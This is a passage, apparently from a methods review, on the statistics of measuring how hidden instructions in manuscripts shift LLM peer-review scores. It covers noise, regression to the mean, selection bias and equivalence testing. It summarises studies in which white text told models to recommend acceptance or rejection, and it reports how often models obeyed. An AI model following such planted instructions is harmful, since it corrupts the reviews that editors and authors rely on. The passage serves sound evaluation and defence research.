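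You can also use reruns to estimate how much the effect on scores varies between documents. In the first example, the single-run differences have a variance of 1.53. Differences between two clean runs have a variance of 1.28, and so do differences between two injected runs. Subtracting half of each from 1.53 leaves 1.53 − 0.64 − 0.64 = 0.25, which is τ². Two runs of each version are enough for all of these estimates. In the planning table, this design takes 700 runs instead of 600 to reach the same precision, so it is a sensible default if you want to report more than a mean.

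Researchers sometimes estimate noise by repeating the whole experiment a few times and taking the standard deviation of the overall results. Wang shows that this wastes information. In an example with 100 questions and five runs, calculating the variance for each question and averaging those variances gave an estimate whose variance was about 500 times smaller.

### Testing the analysis on clean scores

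The clean reruns can also check the statistical analysis. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which studied whether further training makes models less willing to accept oversight or refuse harmful requests. Each of 40 model set-ups answered every question twice, and the analysis compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero about 5% of the time. The intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons on one set of questions, 1 of 40 on another and none of 40 on a third.

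In an experiment on hidden text, the equivalent is to compare two sets of clean scores using the same test that compares clean scores with injected ones. A single comparison proves little, since a faulty test can still give the right result once. Repeating the comparison across several models and review prompts gives a rough false positive rate.

But a null test can't detect this kind of pseudoreplication. When both sets of scores are clean, the true difference is zero for every document, so the effect doesn't vary between documents (τ = 0). An analysis that counts runs as documents would then have about the right standard error, and would fail only when a real instruction affected some documents more than others. Kaplan guards against this by resampling whole questions in the bootstrap, so that the six paraphrases of most questions don't count as independent evidence.

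The timing of the reruns matters too. Kaplan found that readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. If an experimenter reruns the clean papers a minute after the first run but scores the injected ones a week later, the reruns will understate the noise in the main comparison.

### Claims about one document

For a single document, the standard error of the estimated effect is √((σ₀² + σ₁²)/m), where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores across runs and m is the number of runs per version. Testing more documents doesn't reduce it. If both standard deviations are 0.8 points, one run of each version gives a standard error of 1.13 points. Estimating the effect to within half a point with 95% confidence takes 20 runs per version, and estimating it to within a quarter of a point takes 79.

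Single-run differences therefore exaggerate how much the effect varies between documents. In the example, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.24, while the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. For most documents that seem unusually susceptible, much of that apparent susceptibility is due to chance.

The same applies to comparing several instructions on one paper. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that taking one output per prompt confuses the effect of the prompt with random variation and can make prompts look more important than they are. If someone tries six instructions once each on the same paper, the scores will differ even if all six have the same effect.

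### How repeatable are review scores?

These calculations depend on run-to-run noise, which varies a great deal between models. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had six models review ten conference papers ten times each, with ratings from 1 to 10. The table shows the standard deviation of repeated ratings of the same paper. The other columns use the planning formula to give the number of documents needed to detect a 0.2-point shift, assuming that scores for injected papers are equally noisy and that the effect varies between papers with a standard deviation of 0.5.

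| Model | Run-to-run standard deviation | Documents, one run per version | Documents, five runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 140 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 144 | 68 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 144 | 68 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 155 | 71 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.85 | 333 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 652 | 170 |

In that study's main experiment, Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote 504 papers in different styles without changing the content. When they compared wording typical of native and non-native English writers, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native version of 11.1% of papers and only the non-native version of 10.9%. This noise flipped more than a fifth of the verdicts without favoring either version overall.

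They also compared confident with cautious wording. Gemini's verdict flipped for 25.2% of papers and Claude Sonnet 4.6's for 23.8%, but Claude was probably more sensitive to the wording. Its flips favoured the confident version for 21.0% of papers and the cautious version for 2.8%. Gemini's flips were more evenly split, at 15.1% and 10.1%, so most of them were probably noise.

Many studies instead report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single scores that comes from real differences between documents. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o mini rated 11,513 ICLR submissions three times each from their titles and abstracts, at temperature 0.3. The intraclass correlation was 0.417, so more than half of the variance came from rerunning the model. By the standard formula, the average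 of the three runs would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.68.

Grading exams looks far more repeatable. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) graded 435 geometry exams four times and found an intraclass correlation of 0.991. The model made 28 yes-or-no decisions per exam, and random errors in those decisions partly cancel when the marks are added up.

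The contrast arises partly because the intraclass correlation compares noise with the spread between documents, so it falls when a model gives most documents similar scores. In a smaller sample, 97% of GPT-4o mini's ratings were between 6 and 8. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation would be 0.94 for papers whose expected scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, but only 0.5 for papers whose expected scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Anyone planning an experiment needs the noise in points, which the correlation alone doesn't give.

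A high correlation also applies only to the text that the model rescored. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI system that conducts and grades oral exams for programming students. Regrading the same 50 transcripts five times gave an intraclass correlation of 0.978, but when students took two exams, their scores had a correlation of only 0.313. Some of that gap may reflect real changes in how well students knew the material, but regrading the same transcripts cannot show how much scores vary between exams.

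The reviewing prompt may also affect the noise. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) compared a one-paragraph prompt with a commercial reviewing system, both running on GPT-5.4. On a 100-point scale, the median standard deviation for repeated scores of a paper was 2.8 with the short prompt and 0.7 with the system. Georgantas owns the system, and the comparison covers only ten papers with two reruns each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Part of the reduction in noise may come from averaging, because the system's score is a weighted mean of five scores. If the errors in those scores were independent and equally large, averaging them with these weights would cut the noise by almost half.

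Other evidence is weaker. *APRES* (2026) ran the same LLM reviewers twice and found their decisions more consistent than those of human committees. That standard is easy to meet, since two committees consist of different people and the rerun used the same model. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) generated one AI review for each of 40 cardiology manuscripts and checked reproducibility by reviewing one manuscript a second time. If a fifth of recommendations changed on a rerun, rerunning one manuscript would show no change 80% of the time.

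### Other prompts and other models

Repeating runs and adding documents don't vary the model or the reviewing prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) argues that standard errors should also account for the choice of model and prompt, and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. In one of them, three models judged whether chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and run-to-run noise for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many model calls. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times cut it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

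More data can make the problem worse if it all comes from the same judge and prompt. When Messing compared chatbots using one judge and one prompt, with 2,000 comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The additional comparisons had narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and prompt.

Pairing removes some of this variance from an experiment on hidden text, because a lenient judge scores both versions leniently, but the instruction's effect can still differ between models and prompts. Suppose the average effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across reviewing prompts. With 500 documents, one run per version and a single prompt, the standard error is 0.055 for the effect under that prompt but 0.21 for the effect across prompts in general. Dividing the documents among five prompts, with both versions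 of each document under the same prompt, reduces the 0.21 to 0.11 without extra runs.

By the same reasoning, an experiment with 500 papers and one model has a sample size of one for any claim about LLM reviewers in general. Wanjura and colleagues' average for the three newer model families combines effects close to zero for Claude Opus 4.5 with much larger ones for Gemini 3 Pro, so it's a poor predictor of the effect on a fourth family.

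## What goes wrong when the first score decides which documents or instructions are used?

Some experimenters score the clean versions first, then use those scores to decide which documents to study or which instruction to hide in them. Because the scores are noisy, this selects documents partly because they happened to score high or low on one run, and that luck doesn't carry over to the next.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of accepting any paper on any run, and it reviews 1,000 papers twice with no hidden text in them. On the first run, it rejects about 200. On the second, it accepts about 160 of those 200, because each still has an 80% chance of acceptance, and rejects about 160 of the 800 it first accepted, so about 32% of the verdicts flip. If the experimenter had hidden a useless instruction in the 200 rejected papers before the second run, about 80% of them would still have been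 accepted.

When scores are noisy, documents picked for an extreme score tend to score less extremely the next time. This is called regression to the mean. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), an epidemiology article, the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers remeasure only a group selected by its first measurement.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, criticises this kind of selection in psychology and gives a formula for the size of the effect. If a document's first score is z standard deviations from the average, its expected second score is r × z standard deviations away, where r is the correlation between the two runs. Suppose the documents' expected scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. The correlation is then 1.44/(1.44 + 0.64), or 0.69. Documents that score 2 points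 below average on the first run will average about 1.4 points below on the second, a rise of 0.6 points even without a hidden instruction.

### An instruction that opposes the first verdict

Tomazini and colleagues chose which instruction to hide based on each model's first verdict. They took 90 preprints and 90 published papers in critical care and cardiology, removed identifying details, and asked four chatbots to evaluate each one and recommend acceptance or rejection. They then added white text telling the model to recommend rejection if it had accepted the manuscript, or publication if it had rejected it, and repeated the request. Finally, they tried a prompt that told the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report any it found. Each model reviewed each manuscript once under each of the three conditions, in July and August 2025.

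| Model | Verdicts changed | Changed despite the warning | Noticed the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |
| All four | 84.4% | 76.8% | |

Even without the warning, Claude detected the hidden text in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them, citing ethical violations. Its rate of changed verdicts still includes all 180 manuscripts in the denominator, so the refusals must count as either changed or unchanged. Excluding them would make the rate 52% if they count as changed and 64% if they count as unchanged.

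The models had accepted most of the manuscripts, so 643 of the 720 tests used the instruction to reject. Only 77 used a request for acceptance, which is what real authors hide. The 84.4% figure therefore comes mostly from tests of an instruction that no author would put in their own paper.

### How many reversals could be chance?

Tomazini and colleagues did not review the clean manuscripts a second time, so nobody knows how often the verdicts would have changed anyway. But each model's acceptance rate sets an upper limit. If a manuscript's chance of acceptance is p on any run, then

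expected share of first-run rejections that a rerun accepts = average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

For a given overall acceptance rate, the expected share of first-run rejections that a rerun accepts is largest when every manuscript has the same chance of acceptance, and it then equals the acceptance rate. Likewise, the expected share of first-run acceptances that a rerun rejects is at most the rejection rate.

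| Model | Acceptances reversed | Limit for chance | Rejections reversed | Limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 124 of 153 (81%) | 15% | 25 of 27 (93%) | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 161 of 165 (98%) | 8% | 15 of 15 (100%) | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 177 of 177 (100%) | 2% | 3 of 3 (100%) | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 88 of 148 (59%) | 18% | 15 of 32 (47%) | 82% |

DeepSeek accepted 98% of the clean manuscripts, so chance would have reversed at most about three of its 177 acceptances. All 177 became rejections, which can't plausibly be noise. The other three models also reversed far more acceptances than chance would explain. Even if Claude's reversals include all 19 of its refusals, the remaining 69 are 47% of its acceptances, well above the 18% that chance could explain.

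The reversed rejections are much weaker evidence. GPT-4's 93% is above its limit, but with only 27 manuscripts, an 85% chance of acceptance would produce 25 or more acceptances about one time in five. Claude's 47% is far below its limit of 82%, and still well below the limit of about 70% found by calculating it separately for each specialty. The 82% limit is too high because it assumes that every manuscript had the same chance of acceptance, yet Claude accepted 97% of the cardiology manuscripts and only 68% of those in critical care.

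Claude also wouldn't need to be especially erratic to reverse 15 rejections by chance. Noise alone should produce about as many flips in each direction, so 15 reversed rejections would imply about 30 flips among 180 manuscripts, or 17%. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared a newer model's verdicts on native and non-native wordings of the same papers, they found a similar rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flipped 16.0% of its verdicts, with 7.5% favouring the native version and 8.5% the non-native one.

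The results with the warning prompt weakly suggest that the noise was lower. The 32 manuscripts Claude had rejected still contained the request for acceptance, but Claude accepted only three of them when warned. If noise had produced the first 15 acceptances, it should have produced about as many again, unless the warning made Claude stricter. The warning may have done so, since Claude noticed the hidden text nearly every time and could have marked the manuscripts down for it. Running the clean versions of the 32 manuscripts again would have shown directly how many acceptances noise alone produces.

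Tomazini and colleagues conclude that the warning did not meaningfully reduce the models' susceptibility. The instruction to reject fits that conclusion, because it reversed 550 of 643 acceptances without the warning and 522 with it. But the instruction to accept reversed 58 of 77 rejections without the warning and 31 with it. The researchers didn't use the warning prompt on clean manuscripts, so the models may have resisted the instruction to accept or may have accepted fewer manuscripts of any kind.

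The study's statistical model adjusts for the direction of the instruction, but this can't separate the instruction's effect from regression to the mean, because every accepted manuscript got one instruction and every rejected manuscript got the other.

A change of model version between the first and second reviews is another possible cause. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that the share of papers on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between two versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between two versions of Gemini. A similar change could turn many acceptances into rejections with no hidden text, but it would not make a model prefer the papers it had first rejected. With the instructions in place, GPT-4 accepted 93% of the manuscripts it had first rejected and only 19% of those it had first accepted. Neither noise nor a stricter version explains that difference,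 and Gemini and DeepSeek show the same pattern. Claude's two rates, 47% and 41%, are too close to rule out a version change in the same way, though the change would have had to happen within four weeks.

### Only the papers that scored below 8

Li and colleagues hid the same request for a positive review in all 898 of their papers, but for each model they analysed the injection's effect only on papers with a clean score below 8, where they expected it to be most visible. They ran all 12 models at temperature zero.

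For each model and conference, they report the share of these papers whose score rose ("score up") and the share that reached 8 or more. As before, if the instruction has no effect, the share expected to reach 8 or more by chance is at most the share of all clean scores that were 8 or more.

| Model and conference | Clean score below 8 | Of these, reached 8 or more | Limit for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
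| GPT-4o mini, ICLR 2023 | 69.7% | 91.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, NeurIPS 2022 | 28.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, ICLR 2025 | 59.7% | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, NeurIPS 2022 | 46.7% | 68.6% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ICLR 2025 | 14.3% | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ICLR 2025 | 13.3% | 62.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, NeurIPS 2022 | 79.3% | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ICLR 2023 | 52.7% | 7.6% | 47.3% |

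The instruction clearly worked on GPT-4o mini for the ICLR 2023 papers, where three times as many reached 8 as chance could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash has similar rates at NeurIPS and ICLR 2025, but only the NeurIPS rate is higher than chance could explain. The ICLR 2025 effect is probably real too, since the model and the instruction were the same and temperature zero should keep the noise well below its maximum. The selected papers aren't enough to establish this on their own, because Gemini gave 86% of the ICLR 2025 papers an 8 or more, and many of the few that scored lower may have done so by chance.

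"Score up" has the same weakness. Suppose that 60 of 100 papers always score 8, 20 always score 6, and 20 unstable papers are equally likely to get either. On the clean run, about 30 papers score below 8, including ten of the unstable ones. On a rerun, about five of those ten rise to 8, so the "score up" rate is 17% with no injection. About five of the unstable papers that first scored 8 fall to 6, but they are left out because only papers that first scored below 8 are counted. The mean shift is zero for all 100 papers and +0.33 for the 30 that are counted.

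If all 100 papers were unstable, the rate would be 50%. It would be higher if high scores were more common than low ones. If every paper had a 90% chance of scoring 8, nine out of ten papers that first scored 6 would rise on a rerun.

Noise can produce a substantial "score up" rate even without selection. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared native and non-native wording across all 504 papers. GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher for 17% of papers and the non-native version higher for 14%. For GLM-4.7, the figures were 37% and 34%. None of the six models had a statistically significant preference. The "score up" rates that Li and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are all below 14%, so they could be entirely noise, although the two studies used different models, papers and temperature settings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rates of more than 70% are much harder to explain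 as noise.

A given rate also represents a larger share of all papers when the selected group is larger. Gemini 3 Flash's 62.6% amounts to about 8% of all the ICLR 2025 papers, while GPT-4o mini's 91.9% amounts to 64% of all the ICLR 2023 papers.

### When weak papers are the question

Low-scoring papers are worth studying separately because their scores have room to rise, and because an editor may care mainly about whether hidden text can get a weak paper accepted. An average over all papers would dilute that effect by including papers that would have been accepted anyway.

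The problem arises when one noisy score both defines which papers are "weak" and serves as the baseline. Human decisions can define "weak" instead. Li and colleagues had a decision for every paper, since they balanced their sample between accepted and rejected submissions, so they could have compared clean and injected scores for the rejected ones. The human reviewers may have misjudged some of those papers, but their errors are unrelated to the random error in the model's clean scores, so those scores would still be a fair baseline. Collu and colleagues used human decisions to select their 26 rejected papers.

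This would also help with a model like DeepSeek-V3, which rejected only three of the 180 medical manuscripts. Three manuscripts are too few to show much about the effect of a request for acceptance. The model might have rejected more from a sample of manuscripts that journals had turned down.

When a model accepts no clean versions, as in Choi and colleagues' experiment with a neutral prompt, chance can explain almost no acceptances, even among selected papers.

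### Picking the best instruction

Selecting instructions by their first scores can exaggerate their effect, just as selecting documents can. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose a researcher tries 15 instructions that all raise scores by 0.2 points, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.1. The instruction with the highest estimate will appear to raise scores by about 0.37 points on average.

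Li and colleagues compared variants of the hidden instruction on Gemini 3 Flash. Five variants repeated the same sentence a different number of times, and the "score up" rate ranged from 46.8% to 58.2%, with no trend. Most of the percentages are consistent with a sample of 79 papers, which would give each rate a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. If all five variants worked equally well and their errors were independent, the best would be expected to beat the average by about 6.5 points. The actual gap was 7.1 points, so the best variant may have come first by chance. Variants with different wording had rates from 36.7% to 100%, a range too wide to be explained by chance.

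*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies the same problem in leaderboards that rank language models. It splits each benchmark's tasks at random, ranks the models on one half and scores the selected ones on the other. The second half doesn't affect the ranking, so it gives an unbiased estimate of each selected model's average score. Across 14 benchmarks, the top-ranked model's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. Someone comparing hidden instructions could choose the best one using half the papers and report its effect on the other half.

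### How to avoid the bias

The most direct remedy is to select documents using one clean run and measure the effect against another. Shanks recommends an equivalent approach in psychology, using one test to select participants and a second, independent test to measure them. In the example with an 80% chance of acceptance, the selected papers would have an 80% acceptance rate in both the second clean run and the injected run, so the estimated effect would correctly be zero.

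The extra run need not take many requests, because only the selected documents need it. For the medical manuscripts, rerunning every clean version that a model had rejected would have taken 77 requests in total. Suppose Claude had accepted five of the 32 manuscripts it first rejected when it scored the clean versions again, compared with the 15 it accepted with the injected instruction. If 12 manuscripts were accepted only with the instruction and two only without it, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.013.

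If the model is deterministic, rerunning the clean version just repeats the first score, so the second measurement should come from a sham version.

Clinical trials face a similar problem. A trial of a blood-pressure drug may admit only patients with a diastolic reading of at least 95 mmHg, and their average will fall even if the drug does nothing. Cambridge Blog's *the mean side of the force* (2022) recommends randomly assigning the selected patients to the drug or a control group, so that regression to the mean affects both groups equally. Trials can also give every patient both treatments in turn, but *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* warns that this is impractical when the first treatment has lasting effects. When a model starts each review in a new conversation, the first run doesn't affect the second, so every selected document can have both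 a control run and an injected run.

Researchers can also choose the direction of the instruction at random. If Tomazini and colleagues had tossed a coin for each manuscript, about half of the accepted ones would have received a request for acceptance. The team could then have compared acceptance rates under the two instructions without bias from the first verdict. They could have randomised separately within the accepted and rejected groups so that a small group of rejected manuscripts didn't mostly get the same instruction. Better still, they could have tried both instructions on every manuscript, which would have taken 180 more requests per model. Either design would show how far apart the two instructions pushed the verdicts, but measuring how much each one contributed would still require a second clean run.

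The simplest option is to report results for all documents. When the first score doesn't affect which documents or instructions are analyzed, clean scores that are too high or too low by chance balance out on average. Results for low-scoring papers can be reported alongside the overall results, using a second clean score as their baseline.

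## How should the size of an effect, or its absence, be reported?

A p-value depends on the number of documents as well as the size of the effect. In the ten-paper example, the mean score rose by one point and the signed-rank p-value was 0.0625. Zhu and colleagues tested 1,441 papers. With that many, a rise of only 0.08 points would be significant if the score differences had a standard deviation of 1.5. On the same assumption, their 0.35-point rise in GPT-5-mini's mean rating, from 6.86 to 7.21, is nearly nine standard errors from zero. Chance is then a very unlikely explanation, but an editor can't tell from the p-value whether 0.35 points is a lot.

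Comparing the rise with other influences on the same ratings helps put its size in context. GPT-5-mini rated the clean papers 1.16 points higher than human reviewers did, more than three times the effect of the instruction. The reviewing prompt normally included an example paper for each possible rating. Removing the examples raised the mean rating of the ICLR papers by about 0.5 points, and telling the model to act as the most critical reviewer on a committee lowered it by about one point. (These figures come from the rounded share of papers at each rating.) So an ordinary choice of prompt by the reviewer changed the ratings more than the hidden text did. But unlike a change of prompt, which affects every paper, hidden text gives an advantage only to the papers that contain it.

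### Testing a difference between placements

Zhu and colleagues also tried the instruction in four places in each paper. The model gave 62.7% of papers an 8 when the text was on the first page, 61.1% when it was on the last and 59.2% when it was in the middle. They describe this as a U-shaped pattern.

The 62.7% and 59.2% come from the same 1,441 papers, so McNemar's test is the right way to compare them. An unpaired test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.056. The percentages correspond to 903 and about 853 papers, a net difference of about 50, but the study doesn't report how many papers got an 8 with only one of the two placements. The table shows how much the result of McNemar's test depends on that number.

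| Papers that changed | 8 only with first page | 8 only with middle | p | Difference, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 50 | < 0.001 | 1.8 to 5.1 points |
| 300 | 175 | 125 | 0.005 | 1.1 to 5.8 points |
| 500 | 275 | 225 | 0.028 | 0.4 to 6.5 points |
| 700 | 375 | 325 | 0.064 | −0.1 to 7.1 points |

If a paper's two ratings were unrelated, about 687 papers would have changed. The ratings are surely related, so the difference is probably significant, at least before any correction for the other pairs of placements.

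The gap of 24 papers between the first page and the last is much less secure. McNemar's test would find it significant only if fewer than about 140 papers, or one in ten, changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because text at the start has a stronger influence. Yet when they repeated the instruction three, five, seven or nine times, the number of 8s ranged from 908 to 935, which they describe as minimal variation. Without the paired counts, there is no good reason to treat a gap of 24 papers as an effect and a gap of 27 as noise.

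### Five numbers for the same ten papers

In the ten-paper example, the differences were +1, +2, 0, +1, 0, +2, +2, −1, +3 and 0.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Sum of the differences / 10 | +1.0 (95% interval 0.1 to 1.9) |
| Matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation | (26 − 2) / (26 + 2) | 0.86 |
| Standardised mean difference, using the spread of the differences | 1.0 / 1.25 | 0.80 |
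| Standardised mean difference, using the spread of the clean scores | 1.0 / 1.48 | 0.68 |
| Shares raised, lowered and unchanged | 6, 1 and 3 out of 10 | 60%, 10% and 30% |

The mean difference is in points, so readers can compare it with the scoring scale. It doesn't show how the differences vary between papers, since ten papers that each gained one point would have the same mean. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate, also 1.0 here, has the same drawback.

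The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is the effect size that goes with the signed-rank test. It is the positive rank sum minus the negative rank sum, divided by the sum of the two, and it ranges from −1 if every change is a decrease to +1 if every change is an increase. It leaves out papers whose scores didn't change, so if one paper in a thousand gained a point and the rest stayed the same, the correlation would be 1. It also depends on the numbers assigned to the categories, and drops to 0.75 when the ICLR categories are numbered 1 to 6.

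A standardised mean difference divides the mean shift by a standard deviation, so that experiments with different scales can be compared. Researchers differ in which standard deviation they use, so they should state their choice. Some use the standard deviation of the paired differences, which includes run-to-run noise. Averaging over more runs reduces that noise and makes the standardised effect larger. In the earlier example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the effect varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5. A mean shift of 0.2 points from the same instruction is then a standardised difference of 0.16 with one run per version and 0.33 with ten. Others use the standard deviation of the clean scores, which depends on which papers are in the sample and how much the model distinguishes between them. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Haiku gave every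 clean manuscript a 4, so this standard deviation was zero and could not be used as the divisor.

The shares show the direction of the changes but not their size, and they include changes that are only noise. They are also imprecise in small samples. The share of papers whose scores rose was 60%, with a 95% interval from 26% to 88%.

None of these measures shows how the verdicts changed. With a score of 6 or more counted as acceptance, three of the ten papers gained acceptance and one lost it.

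### What averages hide

For each model, Gao and colleagues report the share of scores that rose, the average rise, the share that fell and the average fall. Readers can calculate the mean shift from these. The main results table also gives an error figure for each model, which closely matches the average size of the change regardless of direction.

| Model (text-only input) | Raised | Average rise | Lowered | Average fall | Mean shift | Error figure |
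|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 36.5% | 1.17 | 1.2% | 1.00 | +0.41 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.9% | 1.04 | 22.7% | 1.20 | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 1.14 | 25.6% | 1.13 | −0.15 | 0.43 |

The three models are equally susceptible as measured by the error figure, but the request for praise mostly helped papers with ChatGPT-4o and mostly hurt them with the other two.

The four numbers also help explain a change in the mean. Gao and colleagues conclude that models resist hidden text better when they also receive a paper's figures and tables as images. ChatGPT-4o's mean shift did drop from 0.41 to 0.29, but about half of that drop came from larger losses rather than smaller gains. Six papers lost an average of 2.17 points with images, while two lost one point each without them. Larger losses are still a response to the hidden text, so that part of the drop isn't evidence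 of resistance.

*Beyond Imitation* reports a more extreme case. Its system, Multi-Layered Review, scored 50 rejected papers with and without inserted text, and a separate LLM also estimated scores from the written reviews. By those estimates, the mean shift was 0.70 points for Multi-Layered Review and 0.72 for a rival system, AI Reviewer, but the standard deviations of the changes were 2.46 and 0.98. Most papers' scores changed by similar amounts under AI Reviewer, while some changed a lot under Multi-Layered Review.

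The reviews suggest why. Multi-Layered Review detected the inserted text in eight of the 50 papers and treated most of them as serious ethical violations. Its scores rose by an average of only 0.26. If the eight papers lost four points each, the other 42 must have gained an average of 1.07 points. That split alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.9, close to the reported 1.85. The individual scores would show whether the papers split this way, in which case the average of 0.26 would not describe either group.

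Averaging over criteria can hide a change too. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven kinds of behaviour in a model after further training. Two changed clearly, but the overall score didn't. Kaplan had chosen those two after seeing the results, so the main study tested them with new questions. One of them had dropped by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run, but dropped by about 12 in the main study. An experimenter who finds that hidden text affects only one criterion in a rubric should also check it on new papers.

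### "Not significant" is not "no effect"

The 0.26-point rise in Multi-Layered Review's own scores isn't significant (p ≈ 0.3). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with no average effect or with a rise of three quarters of a point. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference, which is not evidence that there is none. A statistical test can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero.

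The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST:

1. Before scoring anything, choose the smallest mean shift that would matter, for example 0.25 points. This is the margin.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true shift is −0.25 or lower.
3. Test the hypothesis that the true shift is +0.25 or higher.
4. If both tests reject at the 5% level, conclude that the true shift is between −0.25 and +0.25.

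Suppose the score differences for 400 papers have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1.2, which gives a standard error of 0.06. The mean is 0.30 (5 standard errors) above the lower limit and 0.20 (3.3 standard errors) below the upper limit. The larger of the two p-values is 0.0005, so both tests reject their null hypotheses, and any average effect is smaller than the margin.

The procedure succeeds exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin, so checking the interval is enough. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error. The table compares this example with three others that have the same standard deviation.

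| Papers | Mean shift | 90% interval | p, ordinary test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.40 | Smaller than the margin |
| 50 | 0.05 | −0.23 to 0.33 | 0.77 | Inconclusive |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | < 0.001 | Real, but smaller than the margin |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | < 0.001 | Larger than the margin |

The first two experiments found the same shift, and neither is significant, but only the first supports a claim that the instruction hardly matters.

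### Choosing the margin

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. Researchers who choose it afterwards can nearly always find one wide enough for the test to succeed. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two models' audio adjustments on a five-point quality scale, with a margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the test succeeded, but it would have failed with a margin of 0.20.

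There are several ways to justify a margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reported results for 5 and 7. Medicine has a more direct approach. In an example from *Making 'null effects' informative*, back pain is rated on a 100-millimetre scale, and 9 millimetres is the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better. The equivalent for a journal would be the smallest shift in scores that changes which papers the editor accepts.

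An equivalence test with a wide margin is easy to pass. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, allowed a difference of 10 percentage points between the languages. All 12 models it tested for equivalence passed, although McNemar's test detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for comparing puzzle sets, but few editors would accept hidden text that raised the acceptance rate by nearly that much.

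Many researchers set no margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Researchers who set no margin can still report the narrowest one their data would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible. One of its comparisons, with 33 items, could exclude only effects beyond 0.427 standard deviations, and the study treats that result as inconclusive.

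### Power depends on the pairs that change

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For the sign test and the signed-rank test with zeros removed, power depends on the number of non-zero differences, not the number of papers. If three quarters of the changes are rises, the sign test needs about 30 non-zero differences to reach significance 80% of the time. That takes about 100 papers if 30% of the scores change, and about 600 if only 5% do.

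Noise produces more non-zero differences but lowers the test's power. If an instruction raises 10% of scores and nothing else changes, about 80 papers are enough for 80% power. If noise changes another 30% of scores, half of them up and half down, the share of papers with a non-zero difference grows from 10% to 40%, but the experiment needs about 310 papers for the same power because the instruction's effect is harder to distinguish from the noise.

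Equivalence tests also need more papers when more verdicts flip. For verdicts, Singh gives the required number as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

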